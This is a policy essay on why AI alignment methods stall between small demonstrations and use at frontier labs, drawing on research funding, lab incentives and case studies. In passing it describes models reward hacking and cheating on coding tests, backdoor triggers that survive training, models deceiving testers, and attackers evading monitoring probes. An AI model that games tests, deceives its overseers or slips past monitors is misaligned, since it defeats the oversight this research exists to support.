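In 2022 Congress required every part of the Pentagon with an SBIR program to hold Open competitions. Congress let the whole program lapse in 2025, and it stayed lapsed for six months until President Trump signed a law on April 13, 2026, renewing it through September 2031, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). The Air Force has since reopened its competitions. It normally awards about 1,400 contracts a year, worth more than $1.4 billion, according to Air Force Materiel Command's *AFWERX, SpaceWERX open new SBIR/STTR solicitations following reauthorization*.

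From fiscal 2027, agencies must limit how many proposals a company can submit. This could help with one of the problems found in the Air Force study, where traditional awards seemed mainly to lead to more SBIR awards. In 2019 only about a quarter of the Pentagon's SBIR winners had won no award in the previous three years, compared with about half at the Department of Energy. Howell found the largest benefits among newcomers, so moving money toward them should make the program more effective. But the cap won't do much if the companies that win repeatedly also write the best proposals.

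The law also creates "strategic breakthrough awards" of up to $30 million to turn Phase 2 prototypes into working systems and commercial products. A company needs at least one earlier Phase 2 award and must match the money dollar for dollar with new private investment or government money from outside the program. For Pentagon awards, a senior acquisition official must also commit to including the technology in a service's budget plan. This commitment addresses the handoff gap by making a future user plan for the cost before the developer gets the money.

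A company that meets all these conditions has a prototype, outside funding and a likely buyer, so it has a good chance of succeeding without the award. The awards could still be worthwhile if these companies would otherwise run out of money while waiting for the budget. The same kind of cutoff comparison could test this if agencies keep their rankings.

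## Applying the idea to alignment methods

For an alignment method, the valley of death is the gap between a toy demonstration and a trial in a frontier lab's own training or monitoring. Researchers at Anthropic have taken one method through both stages.

### From a toy demonstration to Claude Sonnet 4

The method addresses the problem of training an AI system that is smarter than the people supervising it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a weak language model in place of the human supervisors. The weak model labels training examples for a stronger one, and some of its labels are wrong. If the strong model learns these mistakes, it may be no better than the weak one.

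The researchers scored each method by how much the strong model improved on its teacher. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means the strong model did as well as it would have with correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% of answers right and the strong model would get 80% with correct labels (invented figures), a method that brings it to 70% scores 0.5.

In the toy demonstration, the teacher had 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the student had 4 billion. The main task was to judge which of two chat answers was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then looked for better methods on their own and reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

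Another of the agents' methods scored 0.78. It first prompts the untrained strong model to choose between two answers, using several wordings and both answer orders. It then estimates which of the teacher's labels are likely wrong, corrects them using the strong model's choices, and trains the strong model on the result.

Wen and colleagues tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, with Anthropic's production training infrastructure. The result improved by half a point, which is within the noise. Sonnet's initial preferences were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect they asked for the preferences badly by allowing only a one-word choice and not letting the model reason first.

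This failure doesn't fit a funding gap or a handoff gap, because the same company developed the method and was willing to test it at scale. The failure is also only one trial of one method. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, calls the method the agents' most effective, but at least one other scored higher in the toy demonstration. Anthropic didn't try any of the others on Sonnet.

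An earlier test had shown signs of the problem. When the researchers moved two of the agents' methods from chat to mathematics and coding, the better one scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The other scored 0.75 in mathematics but made the coding results worse, because it relied on the untrained strong model's own answers, which were much poorer for code.

*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) adapts NASA's readiness scale for machine learning. The adapted scale starts at level 0, so its numbers don't match the Pentagon's. At level 2, researchers work in testbeds with simulated or benchmark data. At level 4, they try the technology on real data for a real purpose, and at level 5, the research team hands it to a product team. Lavin and colleagues place the valley of death at this handoff, because managers struggle to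 find resources for the technology and fit it into their plans. On their scale, the toy demonstration was at about level 2 and the Sonnet trial at about level 4.

Google DeepMind's experience with a monitoring method illustrates the work needed to get from a toy demonstration to real use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity. It adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, while having a second language model read every conversation could double that cost. Earlier research had shown that probes were promising, but probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, where they can miss a harmful passage among thousands of harmless words.

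Training on long prompts would have raised costs more than tenfold. The team instead redesigned the probe to base its score on the most suspicious parts of a prompt rather than an average over all of it. They also sent the cases where the probe's score was inconclusive, around 8%, to a language model. Together, the probe and the language model made fewer errors than either alone, although the margins were uncertain. Google used these findings when it deployed probes in Gemini, but attackers who adapt to the defenses can still often get past them.

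### What safety researchers needed for their results

In 2026 a study on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, examined how often safety research depends on the most capable models. It covered 521 papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, taken from three annual reviews of the field. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, used written rules to score them based on the text, the publication date, the models the researchers had used and the best model available at the time. For 44 contributions there was too little evidence to give a score.

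| What the central result needed | Contributions | Share of the 477 scored |
|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 59 | 12.4% |
| Only models below the frontier | 248 | 52.0% |
| Stronger models helped, but weaker ones were enough | 157 | 32.9% |
| A frontier model | 13 | 2.7% |

So 64.4% of the results needed either no model or only models below the frontier. A paper that used a frontier model counted as depending on it only if there was evidence that a weaker model wouldn't have been enough.

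The scores are rough. The author scored ten papers by hand and agreed with the language model on only five, though every disagreement was by one step and none involved the frontier category. The author also had the model rescore 100 papers under rules that favored one answer or the other. The share that needed a frontier model stayed between 0% and 5%, while the share that stronger models had helped ranged from 30% to 40%. The finding that few results needed a frontier model is therefore more reliable than the split between the two middle categories. But the sample leaves out unpublished work inside the labs, where researchers probably depend on frontier models most.

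Papers with at least one author at a frontier lab made up 36.3% of the contributions whose affiliation was known, but 52.0% of those in the top quarter by citations per year. Access to better models may be part of the reason, since stronger models helped with 47% of the lab papers and 28% of the others. But only 6% of the lab papers needed a frontier model, and labs also employ well-known researchers whose work attracts attention anyway.

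The study measured what researchers needed to establish a result, not whether anyone later used it. A result from a small model can be used quickly or never. In December 2025, researchers outside the labs published activation oracles, language models that describe another model's internal activity in words. *Contributing to Technical Research in the AI Safety End Game* reports that within months Anthropic had used a technique based on them to look for hidden misbehavior in its Claude Mythos model.

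The 64.4% includes theory and other work that nobody would put into a product, so it doesn't measure the share of alignment methods that stall. It does suggest that outside researchers can produce many demonstrations without a frontier lab's help, though they would need a lab for the next stage.

### Whether a lab would pay

The staged-investment model of Ford and his colleagues applies to this next stage. Suppose, using invented figures, that adapting a method to a frontier lab's systems costs $5 million and has a 0.3 probability of working. Ignoring later costs, the method has to be worth at least $5 million ÷ 0.3, or about $16.7 million, to whoever pays, if it works.

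A lab that values the method at $10 million expects only $3 million back on its $5 million, so it declines to continue. If the method is worth $100 million to society, the expected benefit is $30 million, six times the cost. Work on the method then stops after the toy demonstration, even though the lab's decision was sensible and continuing would have been worthwhile for society.

The answer depends heavily on the cost of the trial. If the lab's engineers could try the method for $500,000, the method would need to be worth only about $1.7 million, and the same lab would go ahead. Many alignment methods require little more than changing the training data or the prompts, so some trials may be cheap. Others could use scarce computing power, delay a release or make the model worse at other tasks.

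A test between the two stages could also change the lab's decision. Suppose someone can test methods on a medium-sized public model for $1 million each, and half of them pass, including all those that would work at the lab. A method that passes then has a 60% chance of success at the lab, so the lab can expect to get back $6 million for the $5 million it spends.

But the lab wouldn't pay for the test. The test costs $1 million and has an even chance of leading the lab to spend another $5 million, so the expected cost is $3.5 million, for an expected return of $3 million. If a charity or government paid for the test, the lab's expected cost would fall to $2.5 million, which would make the project worthwhile. This only works if success on the medium-sized model is a good predictor of success at the lab.

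### Where the comparison with hardware weakens

Code costs almost nothing to copy. Anthropic has published the code and data from the weak-to-strong experiments, so another lab can start from them without building anything, whereas a navy that wants to try a railgun has to build one. This should make handoffs easier, though public code may need a lot of adapting because each lab has its own training system. Easy copying also brings back the problem Arrow described, because a lab that pays for the middle stage can't charge the rivals who benefit.

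Few organizations can run a full-scale test. An outside team can train a small public model, but it can't put a new method into the training of Claude or Gemini without the company's cooperation. Labs have sometimes given outsiders limited access. In 2023 OpenAI let some academic researchers fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on their own examples), according to *AI labs can boost external safety research*. An outside team is more like a defense contractor with one possible customer than a software start-up, because it can't settle a disagreement over whether its method works by testing it somewhere else.

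Avoided harm also has no market price. A company can measure the computing power a safety method uses and the sales it loses, but not the value of preventing a disaster. *AI safety has 12 months left*, an essay by a venture investor, says that companies racing to release models see safety as "a measurable cost protecting against risks nobody can yet prove exist". That description doesn't fit some methods, because customers will pay for the results. A lab can profit from a method that prevents cheating, for example, if customers want a coding assistant that doesn't cheat on its tests. The difference between a method's value to the lab and its value to society is probably largest for methods aimed at rare or future catastrophes.

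Most importantly, the AI systems that matter most may not exist yet, whereas the Navy could test its laser on the kind of ship that would carry it. Jan Leike, one of the weak-to-strong researchers, told Transformer in *No, alignment isn’t solved* that the field was still working "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman yet. Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, similarly thinks that overseeing systems less intelligent than people shouldn't be very hard, and that the difficulty comes with systems smarter than their overseers (*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*).

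If they are right, even production use in a current model is only partial evidence that a method will work when it matters most. A successful trial at a frontier lab would show that the method works on that model, so researchers would have to test it again on later ones.

### Realistic scale or small models

Ajeya Cotra argued in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) that researchers should try to align large models on tasks where the models could outperform people. She contrasted this with "demos in small-scale artificial settings". She expected that practicing on something close to the real problem would build useful know-how and infrastructure, and that some lasting solutions might depend on how large models behave. One objection is that a small experiment can isolate why a method worked, which is hard to do in a large model because so much happens at once.

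A toy result for inoculation prompting failed under more realistic conditions. Models trained on examples of bad behavior, such as code that cheats on its tests, can become misaligned in other ways too. Inoculation prompting adds an explicit instruction to behave badly to the training examples. The model then tends to learn the behavior as a response to that instruction, and shows less of it when the instruction is removed. In simple experiments, a line such as "You are a malicious evil assistant" was enough to produce this effect.

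*How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* tested this on subtler cheating, in which the code looked like an honest but lazy attempt. Short instructions made little difference to the signs of misalignment, and only a long prompt adapted from the one used to create the examples worked. This is probably because "reward hack whenever you can" doesn't describe the subtle behavior well enough for the model to recognize it. If so, developers would have to know in detail what they wanted to prevent, which makes the method less useful.

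This is weaker evidence against toy demonstrations than it first appears. One commenter pointed out that a long prompt might reduce misalignment by making the model learn less of everything, and the experiment didn't rule this out. Anthropic had also found that inoculation worked against cheating that arose during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The experiment with subtle cheating instead trained models on finished examples, so the kind of training may matter as much as the realism.

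In *Omniscaling to MNIST* (2025), Alex Cloud argues for very small experiments. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits that even simple programs can learn to read. Cloud can train 256 models on it in 15 seconds with one graphics processor. He recommends that researchers try a new idea on MNIST first and drop it if it fails there, because an idea that works only on today's language models may not work on very different future systems.

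Cloud used MNIST in three safety projects. In one, he and his colleagues found that a language model could pick up another model's preference for an animal by training on number sequences the other model had written. They then produced a similar effect in small MNIST digit classifiers, which suggested that the effect was a general property of neural networks.

Cloud admits that his rule is false if taken literally. Some abilities, such as doing AI research, appear only in large models, so nobody can study them on handwritten digits. A commenter objected that researchers who use MNIST as a filter will throw away many good ideas because it is so easy. Small language models avoid part of this problem. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a 2026 conference paper, uses a model with 4 billion parameters to compare three kinds of protection against cheating. A model of that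 size can cheat on coding tests but takes little enough compute to train repeatedly.

The argument for small models may become stronger as AI systems do more of the research. In *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt argues that computing power, instead of people's time, could then limit how many experiments researchers can run. In his example, an AI researcher uses 1,000 units of computing power to design an experiment that takes a million units to run. If an equally useful version could run on a model that needs one hundredth as much computing power, it would be worth using 10,000 units to design it. The total would fall from about a million units to 20,000, so researchers could run 50 such experiments with the computing power that one used before.

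*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, provides some direct evidence on how well methods transfer to larger models. AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten problems, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth), in models with roughly 2 billion to 7 billion parameters. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one processor. For every problem, the method chosen for further testing also helped on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. That is encouraging, but none of these larger models can have had more than about 33 billion parameters.

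Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes a separate test on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. An agent running on a weaker Claude model found a method that closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released model. Because the agent searched for the method on Opus itself, the result suggests that automated research can work on a production-scale model, but it doesn't show whether methods found on small models will transfer to one. The researchers didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

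Whether small models are a good guide to large ones also depends on the problem. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) measured how much computing it takes to correct a problem in models of different sizes. In public models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, correcting false answers took about the same amount at every size. For risky attitudes, such as a stated wish for power, the amount grew roughly with the square root of size, so a model 100 times larger would need about ten times as much. Canale also planted a hidden behavior that appeared only in response to a particular trigger. Training removed it quickly if the trainers knew the trigger, but at four of the five sizes it survived training that didn't target it.

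Canale also proved that, under certain assumptions, trends from small models will be too optimistic. As an invented example, suppose the effort is 10√N + 0.1N^1.5, where N is a model's size relative to the smallest one tested. The second term is only about 1% of the total for the smallest model, so it is easy to miss. A trend based on the smallest models would predict an effort of about 1,100 for a model 10,000 times larger, but the formula gives 101,000. The proof assumes that the effort is a sum of terms that each grow at a steady rate, which may not be true of real systems, and Canale makes no claim about frontier models.

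Researchers can sometimes check whether a large model meets the condition a method depends on before they run a full trial. The method that failed on Sonnet needed the untrained model to have clear preferences between answers. Measuring those preferences takes no training, so Anthropic could have first tried several ways of asking for them and trained the model only if one way gave a strong enough signal.

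## Who is responsible for scaling an alignment method

Anthropic's researchers developed the weak-to-strong method and could then try it on Anthropic's own model. A method from a university has no such path, because nobody at the university can run the trial and nobody at a lab has to. It might therefore stall even if it would have worked. The argument has four premises:

1. To scale an alignment method, a team needs large models, access to a training process and sustained engineering.
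2. Academics lack these, and universities reward them for new results.
3. Frontier labs have them, but a lab that scales a method bears the cost while others share the benefit. Labs also prefer methods that suit their products or their own research.
4. No third party has both the duty and the means to do the work.

The conclusion is that some methods that would work in a frontier model stay undeveloped.

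This argument combines the two usual explanations for the valley of death. One is the problem Arrow described, where a lab won't pay because others would benefit. The other is a handoff gap, where scaling the method is nobody's job. But the conclusion also needs an unstated premise, that some of the methods nobody scales would have worked. If they would all have failed, the four stated premises could be true and nothing would be lost.

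### What outsiders can test

A team's needs depend on whether its method acts on a finished model or during training. Developers of a monitor for a finished model need access to the model's internal activity and realistic conversations to test the monitor on. A method that changes how a model learns has to be part of the training run and work alongside everything else the lab is teaching the model. Both kinds of method can take a lot of engineering, as Google DeepMind's probes did.

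Outsiders can do some of this work on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of a year's work in the field, reports that the leading Chinese developers mostly publish their models' weights but not their training data. One such model, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, matched the best models on some benchmarks, although the reviewers doubted that it was really as good. An outside team can attach a monitor to such a model or train it further, but without the data the team can't repeat the original training with a new method added. Open weights therefore help most with methods that developers apply to a finished model.

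Large models also take a lot of computing power to train, even when the weights are free. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, found that frontier labs don't use most of the world's AI compute, though OpenAI and Anthropic seem to be growing theirs faster than the industry as a whole. That doesn't mean a university group can afford the rest. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Reliable figures for academic safety researchers are much harder to find, so the claim that they lack compute rests more on this contrast than on measurements.

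According to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), only AI companies have the logs of how people use their models, the reports of safety incidents, the fine-tuning data and the results of internal tests. Academic partnerships usually give researchers tightly limited access, and the company has to approve what they publish. For a monitoring method, lacking the logs may matter more than lacking computing power, because a team that has never seen real traffic can't easily tell how often its monitor would raise a false alarm.

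These shortages matter less for toy demonstrations, since few of the results in the study of 521 papers and posts needed a frontier model.

### What academics and companies publish

Academic incentives are harder to document than academic resources. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, suggested that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, suits universities because it doesn't require the largest models and lends itself to papers. By the same reasoning, scaling suits them badly, because a group that spends two years getting somebody else's method to work on a bigger model may produce only one unoriginal paper, or none if the method fails. This account is plausible, but Delaney and colleagues didn't test it.

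Strauss and colleagues compared research on generative AI from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 and used a language model to pick out the 1,178 that dealt with safety and reliability. For most comparisons, they divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions.

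| | Six universities | Five companies |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability papers, before dividing credit | 795 | 383 |
| All generative AI papers, after dividing credit | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Share of these on safety and reliability | 12% | 16% |
| Citations of all generative AI papers | 78,858 | 119,845 |
| Citations per paper | 22 | 78 |

The universities published about twice as many safety papers as the companies, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety research than any of the universities. The companies' lead came mostly from papers on alignment and on testing models, while the universities were much more prominent in research on ethics and bias.

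These figures are strong evidence that the labs don't leave alignment to others. They probably understate the companies' lead, because the data omit about 13,000 citations of one OpenAI paper. But citations measure attention, and other researchers may cite a lab's paper because the lab's product is widely used. Citations also don't show whether anyone put the method into use.

They also don't show what happens to methods developed outside the lab, which is what the ownership argument is about. A lab can be very productive and still ignore outside work. Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly little co-authorship between the companies and the universities, which is consistent with labs ignoring outside work. But they also noted that researchers constantly move between the two. A doctoral student who develops a method and then joins a lab may bring it along without a joint paper to record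 the transfer. DARPA's technologies lost their best advocates when program managers left, but in AI the advocate may be leaving for the organization that could use the method.

### The people and computing power inside a lab

Arb Research estimated that safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of the five frontier labs it compared, and less than 1% at one. But it also estimated that more than 500 full-time-equivalent workers do what it calls iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model based on its outputs. Most of them work on the teams that turn a newly trained model into a product.

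Whether those people count affects the size of the field, but it matters even more for handoffs. In the military example, DARPA developed the helicopter sensor and a program office had to install it. Inside a lab, the safety team is often in DARPA's position and the product-training team in the program office's. The product-training team can put a method into a model, but it also has a release date and a list of things the model must do well. A larger safety team would produce more methods for the product-training team to consider without giving it more time to do so.

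Anthropic's *Alignment* page says its alignment team's tasks include developing methods, environments and datasets for training Claude. So at least one lab has given a team responsibility for getting alignment methods into its models. That responsibility covers Claude, but it doesn't oblige anyone to look for promising methods at universities or to help a rival use what the team finds.

This responsibility can also disappear. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning systems smarter than people. It gave the work to its Superalignment team, which it has since disbanded. By the end of 2025, according to Arb Research, OpenAI had named no successor to the team and had no public alignment agenda, although it had several other safety teams.

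There are few figures on how much compute safety research gets. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute from July 13 to July 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate covers only one company and one week, and it relied on employees' best-effort labels.

How a lab labels its work matters because safety and capability research overlap. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would count any computing that makes models more capable as capability research, even if it also makes them safer. Under that rule, a training run that used a new alignment method would usually be capability research, because it would also make the model more capable. A lab could therefore scale many alignment methods and still report that only a small share of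 its computing went to safety.

### What safety work displaces

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models how a lab divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. More for safety means less for one of the others. In the starting allocation, 50% goes to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. The 5% is an assumption. It equals 9% of the compute used for research, which is somewhat higher than Anthropic's estimate.

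If the extra chips come from customers, they get less service now, but better models still arrive on schedule. If the chips come from capability research, safety researchers gain time before each more powerful model arrives, but customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that become available once capability research is finished. Which source is better depends mainly on how many of those chips customers could eventually use. In Gan's main scenario, it is better to take the extra chips from customers if they could use more than about 64% of the lab's compute once capability research is finished. Otherwise, it is better to take some from capability research too.

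Moving one percentage point of the lab's compute from capability research to safety delays the end of an 18-month development period by only 0.11 months, or about three days. One percent of OpenAI's planned spending on compute in 2026 would be $500 million, a hundred times the $5 million assumed earlier for a trial of one method. If real trials cost anywhere near $5 million, a shortage of chips is unlikely to stop a lab from trying a single method. The limited time of the few engineers who understand the training system, or the risk of spoiling a release, seems a more likely obstacle.

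In Gan's model, a regulator makes the decisions and the lab has no aims of its own, so the model can't show that labs spend too little on safety. Gan looks for evidence of what a real lab wants in Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing. Customers have wanted more compute than Anthropic could supply, yet at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, including research, free users and internal work. Gan infers that Anthropic values research compute above the revenue from selling that compute, partly because research keeps the company ahead of its rivals. A regulator who also counted the risk of catastrophe would shift some of that research to safety.

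A lab that makes the shift alone loses some of its lead, while the lower risk of catastrophe benefits everyone, including rivals that gave up nothing.

### Methods that labs share and methods they keep

Suppose a method costs $5 million to scale and would be worth $4 million to each of three labs. Its total value would be $12 million, but a lab that expected only its own $4 million would not pay to scale it alone. Each would rather wait for another lab to do the work and publish it.

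If the first lab could keep the method secret, and being the only one with a safer model brought in another $3 million in sales, it would spend $5 million to gain $7 million, so it would go ahead. The other two labs would get nothing or have to pay for the same work again.

The criticism that labs let others bear the cost of safety therefore partly conflicts with the criticism that they keep their safety work secret. Secrecy gives a lab a reason to scale a method, because the lab keeps more of the benefit, but the method then reaches only that company's models. Such a method has crossed the valley of death, though possibly nobody outside the company knows.

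People disagree about how much safety research AI labs leave unpublished. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay, collects accounts from current and former employees. Calvin French-Owen wrote that most of OpenAI's safety work isn't published. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that OpenAI publishes most of its research on existential risk. Both may be right, since French-Owen was mainly describing work on practical dangers such as hate speech and manipulation. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, said he had met resistance to publishing research that drew attention to existential risk.

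The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind held back some generative AI papers for six months and that researchers there had to convince several colleagues before publishing. Two Anthropic researchers described a freer policy, in which teams weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it, and sometimes against commercial harm or the risk of misuse.

The essay suggests several reasons why a lab might hold back a good method. The method might improve a rival's product too. Customers might pay more for the only model with a certain protection. A method that works but costs too much to run could embarrass the lab, because outsiders would ask why the lab wasn't using it. There is some precedent in the self-driving car industry, where people told interviewers that safety knowledge gave their companies a competitive edge.

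There is little evidence that AI labs have such motives. According to the essay, most safety work that goes unpublished probably does so for ordinary reasons, such as a lack of time to write it up. Labs also have good reason to withhold some of it, since a paper on how to break a model's safeguards would help attackers. The essay includes no case of a lab shelving a working alignment method because of its cost, which is the evidence that would best support the ownership argument.

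Unpublished work makes it harder to tell which methods are stuck in the valley. Outsiders may count a method as abandoned when a lab is using it. The essay points out that they may also avoid an obvious next step because they assume the labs have already taken it. If the labs haven't, nobody takes it, even though no one decided against it.

### Which methods labs prefer

To see what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI chose to study, Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 papers on developing AI safely that the labs published between January 2022 and July 2024.

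| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Systems that are safe by design | 2 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Deliberately misaligned models for testing safety methods | 1 |
| Interactions among several AI systems | 0 |
| Controlling systems that may be misaligned | 0 |

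The most popular subject, human feedback, is also the most useful commercially. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also makes a chatbot more helpful and less likely to offend. Within the same subject, Delaney and colleagues thought the labs had less to gain from debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges, because it was too undeveloped to improve the products of the time. They expected research on misaligned test models, interactions among AI systems, and safety by design to progress slowly without outside money.

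The pattern fits the premise that labs prefer work that suits their products, but their preferences changed quickly. By the end of 2025, Arb Research listed Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among the organizations working on control, a subject that had no papers in the earlier count. Anthropic had also tested ways of detecting lies on a set of dishonest models, much the kind of work that Delaney and colleagues had expected companies to neglect. These problems probably came to look less remote as models became more capable, so a lab may soon need a method it now ignores.

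Researchers' own interests, as well as product incentives, may influence which methods a lab scales. Arb Research quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying of researchers that "they're going to work on what they're going to work on". If he is right, an outside method needs somebody inside the lab who finds it interesting, much as the medical imaging project at General Electric needed Griffing and his boss. Without that person, the method may never be scaled, even if the company's leaders would be happy to use it.

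Critics also disagree about what the labs are neglecting. Strauss and colleagues think companies concentrate too much on alignment and testing before release, and too little on the harm products do afterward. Only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers dealt with areas such as misinformation, medical use, persuasion or false statements, compared with 6% of the universities' papers. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial motives and a preoccupation with existential risk, which other critics think the labs take too lightly. Every lab has to leave some safety work undone, so a neglected subject doesn't by itself show that the lab chose badly.

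Publications are an imperfect guide to these choices. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderating and filtering what models produce, although companies use such protections widely. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, which estimates safety's share of each lab's output from publication titles, warns that a company's blog and an index of its papers aren't comparable. Its figures are probably a better measure of how researchers spend their time at DeepMind than at OpenAI and Anthropic.

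Another objection is that labs will adopt any method that works and takes few resources. They do seem quick to take an interest in such methods. Inoculation prompting takes few resources to try, and Arb Research reported that most of the industry was funding work on it within the year. This objection considerably narrows the ownership argument, to methods that take many resources to try, make the product slower or less useful, or guard against dangers that models don't yet pose.

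### Organizations between the two

Several organizations outside the universities and labs work on AI safety, but none has both the job of scaling alignment methods and the means to do it.

The Frontier Model Forum, which the labs set up in 2023 to share safety information, has the right members. In March 2025 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement to exchange information through it on threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new abilities. *On closed-door AI safety research* notes that the public description of the agreement doesn't seem to include methods for dealing with those threats. A lab might therefore learn from the forum that a rival's model had deceived its testers without learning how the rival fixed the problem.

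Independent auditors are gaining access to AI companies, but not to build alignment methods. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan for evaluators from several organizations to work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and track measurements such as compute use. They might notice that a useful method was missing, but developing it would be outside their role.

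Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six AI and chip companies promised to monitor their models' abilities and alignment. Internal teams are to make sure the controls work, and independent auditors and a board committee are to check the results. Gan points out that the accord sets aside no compute for safety research. The accord makes the companies answerable for how their models behave, which may push them to look for better methods, but it doesn't require anyone to take on a particular method.

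Governments and charities pay for research. Arb Research lists the British and Canadian AI safety institutes, the MacArthur Foundation and the grantmaker Coefficient Giving among the funders of unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. It estimates that 10 to 50 people work on unlearning full time. These funders can set their own priorities and commission work on open models, but they can't put the result into Claude or Gemini. They resemble the Pentagon's research office, which could pay for the Joint Fires Network but needed one of the military services to take it over.

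This premise has the best support of the four, although it is always hard to prove that an organization doesn't exist. The absence matters only to the extent that the labs don't scale alignment methods themselves. To fill the gap, a program would have to supply what these organizations lack.

### Neglect or technical failure

The hardest objection to making someone responsible for scaling methods is that most toy methods may not work at scale. The method that Anthropic tried on Claude Sonnet 4 had a keen owner with all the necessary equipment, but it made no measurable difference. If that is typical, the labs are right to pass over most of the methods they see, and a duty to scale them would mainly produce expensive failures.

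As with other technologies, the number of alignment methods that never reach production doesn't show how many were held back by a lack of funding. Suppose researchers demonstrate 100 methods on small models, and labs put five into production and never try the other 95. Perhaps none of the 95 would have worked in production, or perhaps 20 would have, but nobody wanted to pay to scale them.

Funders could tell the cases apart by paying for attempts to scale some of the 95 methods. If 20 of the 95 would work at scale and a funder picked 20 to try by lottery, about four attempts should succeed, and the chance that all of them fail is less than 1%. Twenty failures would therefore be good evidence against widespread neglect, but much weaker evidence that no workable method is being lost. If only five of the 95 would work, a lottery of 20 would have about a 30% chance of missing them all.

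Choosing methods by lottery matters because a funder who picked the most promising ones would learn less about the rest. In practice nobody would spend $5 million on a method that experts consider hopeless, so a funder might first remove the weakest methods and then draw at random from those that remain. The results would apply only to the remaining methods, but those are the ones where neglect would do the most harm.

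A trial also has to be good enough that a failure is evidence against the method. The Sonnet trial may have failed only because of how the researchers asked for the model's preferences. Each team would need the time and money for several attempts, and would have to decide in advance what result would make it stop. Otherwise a team that believes in its method can keep asking for another try, or a lab that never wanted the method can drop it after one failure.

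The teams would have to publish their failures, including the size of the model, the changes they made and the point where the method broke down. If they published only their successes, the share of methods that work would look far too high. The labs could help by publishing their reasons for turning methods down. At present, outsiders usually can't tell whether a method failed technically, for example by making the model worse in a week-long trial, or was neglected because nobody had time to try it.

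Labs have published some failures. Anthropic reported the Sonnet result, and in 2025 Google DeepMind published disappointing results for sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. But both labs were testing methods their own researchers had chosen to pursue, so such results can show how often favored methods fail, but not how the methods they passed over would have performed.

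## Alignment methods that reached production and methods that did not

Researchers have published enough about six alignment methods to follow each one from its first experiments to late 2026.

| Method | What it does | First demonstration | Who scaled it, or tried to | First known production use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Trains a model toward answers that people prefer | 2017, on video games and simulated robots | OpenAI, then the other labs | January 2022 |
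| Constitutional Classifiers | Block dangerous requests and answers | January 2025, on Claude models | Anthropic | May 2025 |
| Probes | Look for signs of trouble in a model's internal activity | 2016, on image classifiers | Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI | By January 2026 |
| Debate | Has two models argue in front of a weaker judge | 2018, on handwritten digits | Nobody at full scale | None announced |
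| Weak-to-strong generalization | Trains a strong model on a weaker one's labels | 2023, on GPT-4 and smaller models | Anthropic | None, after one failed trial |
| Sparse autoencoders | Break internal activity into parts that people can interpret | 2023, on small language models | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | Audits before release |

Three of the six methods clearly reached production, but that doesn't imply a 50% success rate for alignment methods overall. A method becomes well known mostly when a lab works on it, and a method that a university group demonstrated once and nobody picked up would leave little record to trace.

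### From video games to chatbots

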